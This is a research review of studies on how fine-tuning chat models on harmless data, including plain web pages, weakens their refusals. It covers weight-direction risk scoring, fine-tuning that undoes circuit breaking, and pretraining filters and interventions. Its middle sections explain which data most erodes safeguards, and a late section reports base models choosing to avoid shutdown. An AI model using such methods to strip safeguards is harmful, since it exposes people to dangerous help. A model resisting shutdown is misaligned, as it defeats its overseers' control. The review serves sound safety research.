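In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data could weaken its refusals, even if the person training it didn't intend this. A year later Luxi He and colleagues looked for the examples responsible. They found that safety was damaged by training on harmless examples that resembled harmful ones, either in the model's internal activity or in the weight changes they produced. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* that such research has shown that a hundred harmless examples can severely damage safety.

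Later tests on newer models make the effect look less dependable. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained three chat models on He and colleagues' top hundred examples from Alpaca. They gave the models AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, and had another model rate each answer from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help). The average rating was 1.59 for Llama-3.1-8B, 1.20 for Llama-3.2-3B and 1.04 for Qwen3-4B, compared with 1.13, 1.04 and 1.00 after training on ordinary Alpaca examples. The selected examples did more harm than ordinary ones, but only slightly more in two of the three models.

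Nearly all this research fine-tunes models on instructions paired with answers. Morris trained gpt-oss-20b on web pages, which mostly contain neither, so those studies' results apply to his model only if whatever weakens refusals in them also does so when a model is trained on plain documents.

### Learning to answer what the model would have refused

*Safety Offset Learning* proposes that the harmfulness of a training example matters less than the change in behaviour it teaches. If the training data gives a helpful answer to a request the model would have refused, the model learns to answer instead of refusing. It could learn this from a harmless request that sounds alarming, and then answer harmful ones too.

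To test this, the researchers added alarming keywords to harmless Alpaca requests and kept the original harmless answers. They varied the number of keywords and where they put them. The table shows four of the nine conditions for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Keywords added | Training requests refused before training | AdvBench requests not refused after training |
|---|---|---|
| Four, at the start | 100% | 17% |
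| Four, at the end | 94% | 5% |
| Four, scattered | 91% | 69% |
| One, scattered | 33% | 11% |

Four keywords made the model refuse nearly all the requests wherever the keywords were placed, but training badly damaged its refusals only when the keywords were scattered. The proposed explanation is that a model can learn to ignore words in a fixed place without becoming more willing to answer in general, but can't use this shortcut when the words are scattered. The shortcut is also unavailable with a single scattered keyword, but the model seldom refused those requests before training, so it had few refusals to lose. Each condition was trained only once, which is enough to trust a gap between 5% and 69% but not one between 11% and 17%.

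In the main experiment, the researchers rewrote whole requests so that the model was more likely to refuse them. After the models were trained on 1,000 rewritten requests with the original answers, their average AdvBench ratings were 2.82 for Llama-3.1-8B, 2.56 for Llama-3.2-3B and 2.08 for Qwen3-4B. Training on openly harmful examples removed refusals much more thoroughly, with ratings above 4.5.

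A smaller experiment varied only how alarming the requests sounded. The researchers made four versions of the same 100 requests, which Llama-3.1-8B refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the time. After training on each version, the model's ratings were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, respectively. After training on the original wording, its rating was 1.00, about the same as before any training.

This would explain why ordinary Alpaca examples did so little damage. A chat model already answers nearly all of them, so they rarely train it to answer something it would have refused. It doesn't explain why other researchers have found severe damage from unaltered instruction data.

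### Which examples do the damage

In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a rank-8 LoRA adapter on 5,000 unaltered examples from Dolly, another collection of everyday instructions and answers. A separate model scored the safety of Qwen3-8B's answers to harmful questions, and the score fell from about 5 before the fine-tune to below 1 after it.

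They tracked how the weights changed during training and compared this with the change from training the model to prefer safe answers and the change from training it on unsafe ones. The harmless fine-tune moved the weights steadily along the unsafe direction and hardly at all along the safe one. At first, the safety score dropped only from 5 to 4 while movement along the unsafe direction grew from 0 to 6 in their units. Then the weights moved more slowly, but safety collapsed. They saw movement along the unsafe direction in all three models they tried, on both Dolly and Alpaca.

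The "unsafe direction" may not be specific to unsafe behavior. It comes from supervised fine-tuning, while the safe direction comes from preference training, so some of the movement along it could be common to all supervised fine-tunes. *Safety Offset Learning* gives some support for this. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the weight changes from ordinary Alpaca examples overlapped by 0.11 and 0.29 with those from two harmful datasets, although the Alpaca examples did almost no damage.

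The practical test of the directions was more convincing. Wang, Zhang and colleagues worked out the weight change that each training example would cause by itself, and scored the example by how much further this change pointed along the unsafe direction than along the safe one. They sorted the 5,000 Dolly examples by score, divided them into fifths and trained a fresh copy of each model on each fifth. These are the percentages of harmful questions that then got a harmful answer:

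| Model | Riskiest fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Safest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.3 | 29.5 | 10.2 | 7.3 | 2.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.8 | 57.3 | 37.5 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 45.3 | 14.7 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 0.4 |

Fine-tuning the same model on two different sets of a thousand harmless examples from the same collection can produce harmful answers to 71% of the questions in one case and under 3% in the other. The methods of He et al. were much worse at ranking the same examples by risk. After training on the fifth that their gradient-based method ranked riskiest, Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers to 3% of the questions, compared with 39% after training on the middle fifth. The method did better on Llama-2-7B, where the riskiest fifth led to a rate of 22% and the other fifths to rates between 2% and 12%.

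*Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (2025) reports that just reformatting the answers in a harmless dataset can make a fine-tuned model safer or less safe. It also finds that some data strengthens the identity a model learned during alignment, while other data gives it a new identity and weakens its safety.

These runs also used more steps and a higher learning rate than Morris's. They went through a thousand examples ten times in batches of eight, which makes 1,250 steps, at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. Multiplying steps by learning rate gives a crude limit of about 0.06 on how far each trained parameter could move, roughly 20 times the limit for Morris's adapter. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained all of Qwen3-8B's weights at a tenth of that rate, training on the riskiest fifth led to harmful answers to only 11% of the questions. If safety collapses only after the weights have moved a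 good distance, a gentle fine-tune might never move them that far.

### Fine-tunes that left refusals intact

Some harmless fine-tunes do no measurable damage to refusals. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two small chat models with LoRA for one pass over 5,000 Alpaca examples, and tested them on 100 harmful requests before and after. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's refusal rate rose from 82% to 95%, while Qwen3-4B-Instruct's fell from 100% to 99%.

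With 100 requests, a rise from 82% to 95% is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. But it comes from a single training run, and a fine-tune can't raise refusals in a model that already refuses every request. The result agrees with *Safety Offset Learning*, in which the same Llama model, also trained on Alpaca, received an average rating of 1.04. Both fine-tunes were short. Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained for ten passes over their data and found that more Alpaca examples did more damage. The safety score for Qwen3-8B ended at 3.8 with 3,000 examples and at −0.3 with 50,000.

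An older study, *TRACE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), used a much wider range of data. It trained chat models on eight tasks one after another, with 5,000 examples of each. The tasks included science questions, summaries of council meetings, simplified German news and arithmetic. GPT-4 then compared the trained Llama 2 models' answers to 178 requests for hateful content with the original models' answers, and rated most of the comparisons a tie. The researchers concluded that the training had left safety largely unaffected.

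Other abilities declined sharply. The models became markedly worse at following instructions, more so with LoRA than with full training. The 13-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score fell from 43.1% to 2.1% with full training and to 24.7% with LoRA, according to the results table, although the abstract gives the starting score as 28.8%. If refusals were the most fragile part of post-training, one would expect them to decline more than these other abilities.

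One of the eight tasks was also close to training on plain documents. The model read the first part of a Python program and wrote the next line, with no question to answer. But this task was only an eighth of the data, and hateful content is only one thing that a chat model refuses. A tie also doesn't necessarily show that the trained model still refuses. If the original model refuses and the trained one writes something garbled, a judge may well call both answers safe.

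### Answers that are neither refusals nor help

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four chat models with LoRA on five harmless datasets, using four adapter settings and five passes over the data. They gave the models 1,840 harmful questions and judged the answers with Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. They also measured how well each model had learned its new task and how coherent its writing was, which most earlier work did not do.

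The table gives the percentage of answers that Llama Guard called harmful. For each tuned model, it uses the version that was best at the new task:

| Training data | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 | 5.1 | 27.0 | 6.8 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Science questions with reasoning | 10.8 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 5.7 |
| Multiple-choice science (ARC) | 10.7 | 6.5 | 48.7 | 35.8 |
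| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 17.1 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 |

Most of the changes are small, and several are improvements. The two alarming figures, for the Qwen models trained on ARC, mostly reflect a lost ability to answer rather than a loss of safety. The training answers in ARC are single letters, and the tuned models kept writing single letters when asked harmful questions. Llama Guard classified many of these letters as unsafe.

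The results also depended on the test. After training on GSM8K, Llama 8B looked safer than the original on one set of harmful questions and less safe on another. Results for GSM8K vary even more between research groups. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) reports that the success rate of harmful requests nearly quadrupled in models with ordinary pretraining, and *Unforgotten Safety* found severe damage in Llama 2 7B. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found little change after training on the same data, except in Qwen 4B, where the rate of harmful answers fell by two thirds. The groups used different models, learning rates, prompts and judges, so their results don't show how much damage GSM8K does in general.

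Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that harmful answers generally became more common in the first two passes over the data and then less common again, which conflicts with the idea of steady drift. By the last pass, both 8-billion-parameter models were close to their starting rates. The researchers don't know why. If the same happens on web text, a single test at the end of training could miss a temporary loss of refusals, and an early test could overstate how much of the loss is permanent.

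The measurement problem is worse for a model like Morris's. If someone asks it how to pick a lock, it might continue with "How much does a locksmith cost? How do I change a lock?", which neither refuses nor helps. Many studies count an answer as a success for the attacker if it contains no refusal phrase, and by that standard a model that perfectly imitated web pages would be completely unsafe. *Safety Offset Learning* reports a run in which 94% of the answers contained no refusal phrase, but their average harm rating was only 2.47 out of 5.

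Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring the perplexity of the answers, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts the text. That would catch a model that writes single letters but miss the locksmith questions, because they are fluent. A test of a model fine-tuned on web text therefore has to count refusals, real help and irrelevant continuations separately, for both that model and the original, on the same prompts.

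### Would web pages teach a habit of complying?

Besides elasticity, the proposed pull toward pretraining, researchers have suggested several reasons why harmless training could weaken refusals. Only some of these require the training data to contain questions and answers.

To learn a habit of complying, a model has to train on requests it would otherwise refuse, and FineWeb has few of these. Some of its pages are forums where people ask questions and get answers, but a chat model would already answer most of those questions. On a page about pruning roses, the model already gives "I can't help with that" almost no probability, so training on the page can do little to reduce it.

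Pages on subjects such as drugs or weapons could be an exception. A chat model may avoid dangerous details even when it is only continuing a document, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in Marks and colleagues' test, and training on pages that give those details would teach it to stop avoiding them. But such pages are a small share of a filtered crawl. If this mechanism is right, web text should damage refusals less than typical instruction data, which did very little damage in some of the experiments.

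The new identities described in *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* would be a variant of the same idea. Web pages have thousands of authors, none presented as the model's own character, so training on them provides no single replacement for the assistant. It could still weaken the model's default of writing bare text as the assistant.

### Safety in the first few tokens

Another explanation is that alignment acts mainly on the first tokens of an answer. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* attributes this idea to Qi and colleagues (2025). The idea fits Lin and colleagues' finding that chat and base models differ most at the start of an answer.

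If a model's refusals depend on how its answers open, a fine-tune that changes only the openings can have a large effect on compliance. Suppose a model opens its answer to a harmful request with a refusal 98% of the time and complies whenever it opens any other way. If a fine-tune lowers the 98% to 60%, compliance rises from 2% to 40%, even though the model behaves exactly as before after any given opening.

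Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, studied a related kind of concentration, in the choice of words and not their position. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer harmful questions and compared its probabilities with the base model's throughout each answer. The tokens that the chat model favoured most included "I", "'m", "cannot", "but" and "assistant". They took the top 50 and changed the probabilities of those tokens in the base model:

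| Change to the base model | Harmful requests that succeeded, 50 safety tokens | Same change to 50 random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| Made more likely | 0.5% | 35.0% |
| Removed entirely | 41.5% | 34.0% |

The boost multiplied the odds of each of these tokens against any other token by about 148, and a model pushed that hard toward "I cannot" would be expected to refuse. The table doesn't show whether it would still have answered harmless requests. Removing the tokens is a better test of how much safety depends on them, and it raised the success rate by only eight points, so the base model evidently had other ways to avoid a harmful answer. Wang, Shi and colleagues ran this test on the base model, so it doesn't show how much safety the chat model would lose without the same tokens.

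If safety depends on the opening words of a model's answers, fine-tuning on documents should disturb it only weakly. The first five tokens make up 10% of the training tokens in a 50-token answer, but only 0.5% in a 1,000-token web page. The opening of a web page also isn't a reply to a request, so fine-tuning on web pages could leave the opening of the model's chat answers almost unchanged.

### Overlapping gradients

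The remaining explanation requires nothing from the data except that the model trains on it. Every piece of text has a gradient, the direction in which the weights would have to move to raise the loss on it fastest. Training takes a small step the opposite way. Let g be the gradient for the new text, h the gradient for a set of good refusals and η the learning rate. To a first approximation, one step changes the loss on the refusals by

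change ≈ −η (g · h)

If g and h point in similar directions, g · h is positive, and learning the new text also makes the refusals more likely. If they point in opposing directions, learning the new text makes the refusals less likely. If they are at right angles, the likelihood of the refusals doesn't change.

The overlap can be positive or negative, so this explanation is consistent with either a rise or a fall in refusals. It also fits the large differences between examples from the same collection. Bach and colleagues found that examples with large gradients do more damage, as the formula predicts when the overlap is negative.

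This mechanism doesn't require training data in question-and-answer form, so web pages could also damage refusals. To estimate whether they do, anyone with a public chat model could calculate the gradients g for a few thousand FineWeb pages and h for a few hundred refusals, with and without the chat template, and check the sign and size of their product. The calculation needs no fine-tuning, but it would only predict the effect of the first steps, because both gradients change as the weights move.

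FineWeb's gradients may be fairly small for a model that already predicts web pages well. They would be larger for gpt-oss-20b on bare text, because its strong tendency to write chats gives it a high loss at the start of a page. How much the resulting updates affect refusals depends on how much refusals and the tendency to write chats overlap in the layers Morris's adapter changed, which may number anywhere from three to 24.

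### Refusals after training on posts from Twitter

An experiment with posts from Twitter, now X, gives some direct evidence on plain documents. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot*", continued the pretraining of four chat models on different selections of posts, using the ordinary next-token loss. Their main comparison used about 1.2 million tokens per selection. They wanted to know whether popular, trivial posts harm a model more than others do, and one of their tests was AdvBench. The risk scores for Llama 3 8B Instruct, on a scale from 0 to 100, were:

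| Posts used for training | AdvBench risk |
|---|---|
| None | 61.4 |
| Over 100 tokens long | 61.2 |
| Under 30 tokens long | 89.8 |
| No likes, replies or reposts | 64.8 |
| Over 500 likes, replies and reposts | 71.2 |
| Rated high quality | 83.8 |
| Rated junk | 84.4 |

So plain documents can weaken refusals, even if they contain no requests or answers. But the long posts, which are the closest in the study to FineWeb pages, had no effect on the score. FineWeb pages are generally even longer.

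The difference between long and short posts fits the idea that safety depends on opening words, because posts under 30 tokens contain more than three times as many openings as the same number of tokens in posts over 100 tokens. But short posts might also teach a model to reply briefly and without reasoning first. Xing and colleagues found that models trained on short, popular posts often skipped their reasoning. Length also doesn't explain all of the damage. Posts that were both long and unpopular gave a risk of 68.0, nearly seven points more than long posts in general, and high-quality posts did almost as much damage as junk.

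All of these models, including the one that saw no posts, also trained on 5,000 Alpaca examples before the test. The starting risk of 61.4 therefore comes from a model that had already been through a harmless fine-tune, which may have removed some of its refusals. Xing and colleagues say that the decline also occurs without the Alpaca stage.

A later attempt to repair the model trained on short, popular posts used up to 2.4 million tokens from C4, another cleaned web crawl, followed by more instruction tuning. Adding web text helped less than adding instructions, and even the best repair left the AdvBench risk 17.4 points above the starting score. Web pages contain few examples of people politely declining requests, so training on them is a poor way to restore lost refusals.

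The other direct evidence shows a smaller effect. When Yamaguchi and colleagues trained a small adapter for OLMo 2 on Igbo web pages, the model's English safety score barely fell. That experiment resembles Morris's in size and method, while the one with posts resembles Morris's in language. Neither suggests that a gentle fine-tune on long English pages would remove most of a chat model's refusals in a normal chat. The loss could be much larger on bare text, because the model may stop answering as an assistant. What it writes instead of a refusal then depends on what it learned before post-training.

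## What safety a base model has of its own

A fine-tune that turned a chat model fully back into its base model would remove only what post-training had added. The resulting model might still refuse some harmful requests, and it would still lack any knowledge that the developer had kept out of the pretraining data. Judging such a fine-tune therefore requires knowing how safe the base model was.

### Refusals without post-training

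In 2024, researchers gave 100 harmful requests to three base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. They counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". The base models refused 48% of the requests on average and the chat models built on them refused 90%, so by this count the models already refused more than half as often before chat training as they did after it.

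*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) took the usual view that base models don't refuse harmful requests. Differences in the prompts probably explain much of its disagreement with the later test. The 2024 paper gave its base models the bare request, while the later test presented each request as part of a conversation. Qwen's base model worked with its chat model's template. Gemma's mostly repeated the request or wrote nonsense, so the researchers gave it a modified template that called the second speaker "assistant".

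A base model's refusal rate depends on the prompt. In a follow-up test, Pythia 12B, an older open model, refused 13% of the harmful requests when the prompt added only the labels "User:" and "Assistant:". It refused all of them when the prompt also began with a description of an AI assistant that gives helpful, detailed and polite answers. The description didn't mention safety, and many of the refusals were "incompetent" ones, in which the model replied that it didn't understand or couldn't help.

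### Where the refusals come from

The web now contains many chatbot transcripts, and training on the refusals in them may account for the wording of newer base models' refusals, but it can't be the only reason that base models refuse. Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 were trained after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and their refusals often read like a chat model's. But LLaMA 1 also refused about half the requests, although the web pages in its training data are older than ChatGPT. Pythia's training data is older still. LLaMA 1's refusals were short and blunt, while Vicuna, a chat model built on it, gave long moral explanations. People have always written online that they can't help or don't know how, and a character called an assistant is likely to turn down a request for help with a crime.

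Some developers also mix instruction data into pretraining, so their base models have already had some of the training that other developers leave to post-training. Alibaba says it did this for Qwen2, and that it used earlier Qwen models to write some of the pretraining text. It may have done the same for Qwen 1.5, which would explain why the base model handled a chat template so well.

The third suggestion is that filtering causes refusals, because a corpus without unsafe text contains few examples of compliance. Google did filter Gemma 2's pretraining data for unsafe text, but a controlled comparison doesn't support this explanation. *Safety Pretraining* compared 1.7-billion-parameter models that had the same post-training and were then fine-tuned on GSM8K's harmless math problems. Harmful requests succeeded 38.8% of the time after pretraining on raw web data and 43.8% after pretraining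 on only the safest pages. A five-point gap between two training runs is weak evidence that filtering does harm, but it doesn't suggest that filtering produces refusals.

The best evidence that pretraining text shapes how a base model acts as an assistant comes from an experiment on a different behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied only the text about AI. Before any post-training, they told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between two actions, such as accepting a shutdown or avoiding it. The model trained on ordinary data chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing most text about AI lowered this to 31%. Adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems, about 1% of the training data, lowered it to 9%, while documents about badly behaved ones raised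 it to 51%.

### The need for the true base model

Base models also refuse some requests, so a refusal after a web-text fine-tune doesn't prove that post-training survived. On average, chat models refused 90% of requests and base models refused 48%. A fine-tuned chat model that refused 48% would therefore have closed the whole gap. One that refused only 10% would have closed 190% of the gap, which a return to base behavior alone can't explain.

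Compliance is equally ambiguous evidence of whether fine-tuning has recovered the base model. A recovered base model might comply with some of the requests that OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse, as Morris's model did in his informal trials, but so might a damaged assistant or a model that has newly learned to imitate web text.

To test whether the fine-tuned model behaves like its base model, researchers need to give the true base model the same requests in the same prompt. Pythia's rate moved by 87 percentage points when the prompt changed, which is more than the average gap between the base and chat models. The number of requests matters too. With 100 requests and rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference between two models is about seven points, so a test could easily miss a real difference of 12 points. With 500 requests, the standard error falls to about three points.

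Another check is to look at the models' internal activity. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* finds that the direction separating harmful from harmless prompts in chat models already exists in their base models. In the 2024 test, removing this direction nearly eliminated refusals in the Qwen and Gemma base models, but not in LLaMA 1. However, *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that post-training changes the direction, and that the base model's direction has only a limited effect in the post-trained version. If the base model's direction controlled refusals in a fine-tuned chat model as well as it does in the base model, that would be some evidence that the chat model had really returned to its base model's behavior.

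### Knowledge left out of pretraining

Filtering pretraining data can keep a model from learning the information needed for a harmful answer, though it may not teach the model to refuse. OpenAI says it reused GPT-4o's filters on gpt-oss's pretraining data to target chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, points out that developers who mention such filters, including OpenAI, don't describe the method, how much they removed or what effect it had.

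To test how much harm fine-tuning could do, OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that the model still fell short of its threshold for "High" capability. That is mildly reassuring about a light fine-tune of the smaller model on web pages. The result doesn't show that the filter kept the model below the threshold, because OpenAI reports no unfiltered version for comparison.

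O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, made that comparison by training 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without a filter for text related to biological threats. The strict filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, or 8.42% of the main pretraining data. A milder version used a classifier to restore some harmless documents in the last stage of training.

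They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about background knowledge relevant to bioweapons. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the original questions right, so they dropped the questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also ran a version that hid the alternatives and scored each answer by its probability. The filtered models did about as well as chance on this version and lost little or no general knowledge.

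An earlier version of the paper, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), describes an experiment unusually close to Morris's. The researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, at ten times Morris's learning rate, and the models' scores on biological threats didn't change. They also fine-tuned unfiltered models the same way after adding circuit breaking, a post-pretraining safeguard that scrambles a model's internal activity when a chosen topic comes up. The fine-tuning rapidly undid this safeguard, although the articles weren't chosen for any connection with biological threats.

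This supports part of Morris's idea, since training on plain text undid a change made after pretraining and exposed the underlying knowledge. But the researchers had applied circuit breaking through LoRA adapters, so the change was low-rank to begin with. It also covered a single topic, while OpenAI's post-training of gpt-oss was much broader.

Teaching a model knowledge it never had takes far more data. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of papers on the test's subject, and EleutherAI reports that the models still scored noticeably below the unfiltered one. If FineWeb resembles the models' pretraining data, the strict filter would catch about 1,700 of Morris's 20,000 pages, many of them harmless. At 1,000 tokens per page, that is 1.7 million tokens, less than 1% of what O'Brien and colleagues used. A fine-tune like Morris's could make gpt-oss-20b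 more willing to discuss dangerous biology and could expose whatever OpenAI's filter missed. But it could hardly supply the knowledge the filter removed, so the model might well comply but give wrong answers.

Filtering has two limits. The filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one when the prompt contained a passage with the answer, so a user who has the right document can supply the missing knowledge. A model may also work out missing facts from related ones. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Safe Data* with an artificial world of drugs and their effects. They removed every statement that began with a harmful outcome and named a drug that causes it, but kept statements that began with the drug, as a list of side effects does. After harmless fine-tuning, the small model trained on this data answered 43.2% of requests for a drug that would cause a given harm.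 Removing all mention of harmful outcomes brought this close to zero, but cut accuracy on harmless questions from 73.5% to 53.9%.

### Safety taught during pretraining

A developer can also put examples of good behaviour into the pretraining data. *Safety Pretraining* scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 and had another model rewrite the moderately harmful ones with explanations of the risks. It turned the worst pages into dialogues in which someone refuses a harmful request and articles on why the request is wrong. The resulting base model completed 11% of harmful prompts, compared with 44% for an ordinary base model. A chat model built on such a base would still be much safer than most base models if a fine-tune returned it exactly to its base behaviour.

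After post-training and the GSM8K fine-tune, harmful requests succeeded 33.6% of the time with the rewritten pages in the data. Adding the refusal dialogues lowered the rate to 25.1%, and then adding the moral articles lowered it to 20.0%. It fell to about 8% when the researchers also tagged harmful text during pretraining and steered generation away from the tag.

The timing of these additions also matters. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained base models on 600 billion tokens, introducing the additions at the start, after 20%, after 60% or not at all. Until the additions began, the models saw only safe pages. Under ordinary text generation, the models that received the additions after 20% or 60% were the safest, and the one that saw only safe pages was the least safe. After the GSM8K fine-tune, starting at 20% gave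 the best result. An earlier start also means more safety data, but more data didn't consistently make the models safer.

### Whether it lasts

In Tice and colleagues' models, the effect of the documents about AI persisted after post-training. With a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI did so 9% of the time. They then trained the models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The rates stayed roughly the same, with no drift back toward those of the base models.

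That is evidence against elasticity, and there was a lot of training. But all of the new data was in chat format, and some of it was multiple-choice questions like those in the test. This data could have helped preserve the assistant in a way that web pages wouldn't.

Refusals seem to survive fine-tuning less well. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added short first-person comments to about 10% of pretraining documents, in which the future assistant reflects on the text in light of written principles. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens, gave them all the same post-training, and then fine-tuned them on 60,000 samples from a chemistry dataset. On one test, the success rate of harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and models that had seen the comments from the start of pretraining were not clearly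 better protected. Those models remained better than the others at following the principles and choosing safe actions in moral dilemmas, although every model got worse at both.

Refusals also depended more on the format than choices in dilemmas did. When Minder and colleagues replaced the special token that introduces the assistant with the plain word "assistant", refusals broke down in every model, while the choices barely changed. These models learned to refuse in post-training, always after the same token. In the *Safety Pretraining* dialogues, the speakers had many names and roles, which may be why refusals there held up better.

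Li and colleagues tried a more direct method. They inserted a "safe" or "unsafe" label about every hundred words in the pretraining text so that the model would learn to check its own writing. After harmless fine-tuning, no harmful requests succeeded when the developer mixed in some of the original training examples and adjusted the chat template. Without those two measures, which anyone fine-tuning an open model can leave out, 20.75% succeeded.

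None of these experiments fine-tuned a chat model on general web pages, but Tice and colleagues have released models that could be used to test this. Before post-training, their model trained on text about badly behaved AI chose the misaligned action more often than the ordinary model (51% against 45%), but after identical post-training it did so less often. If fine-tuning on FineWeb returns chat models to their base behavior, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI should become the worse of the two again. Imitating FineWeb would not be expected to cause this reversal, because both models would be learning from the same pages.
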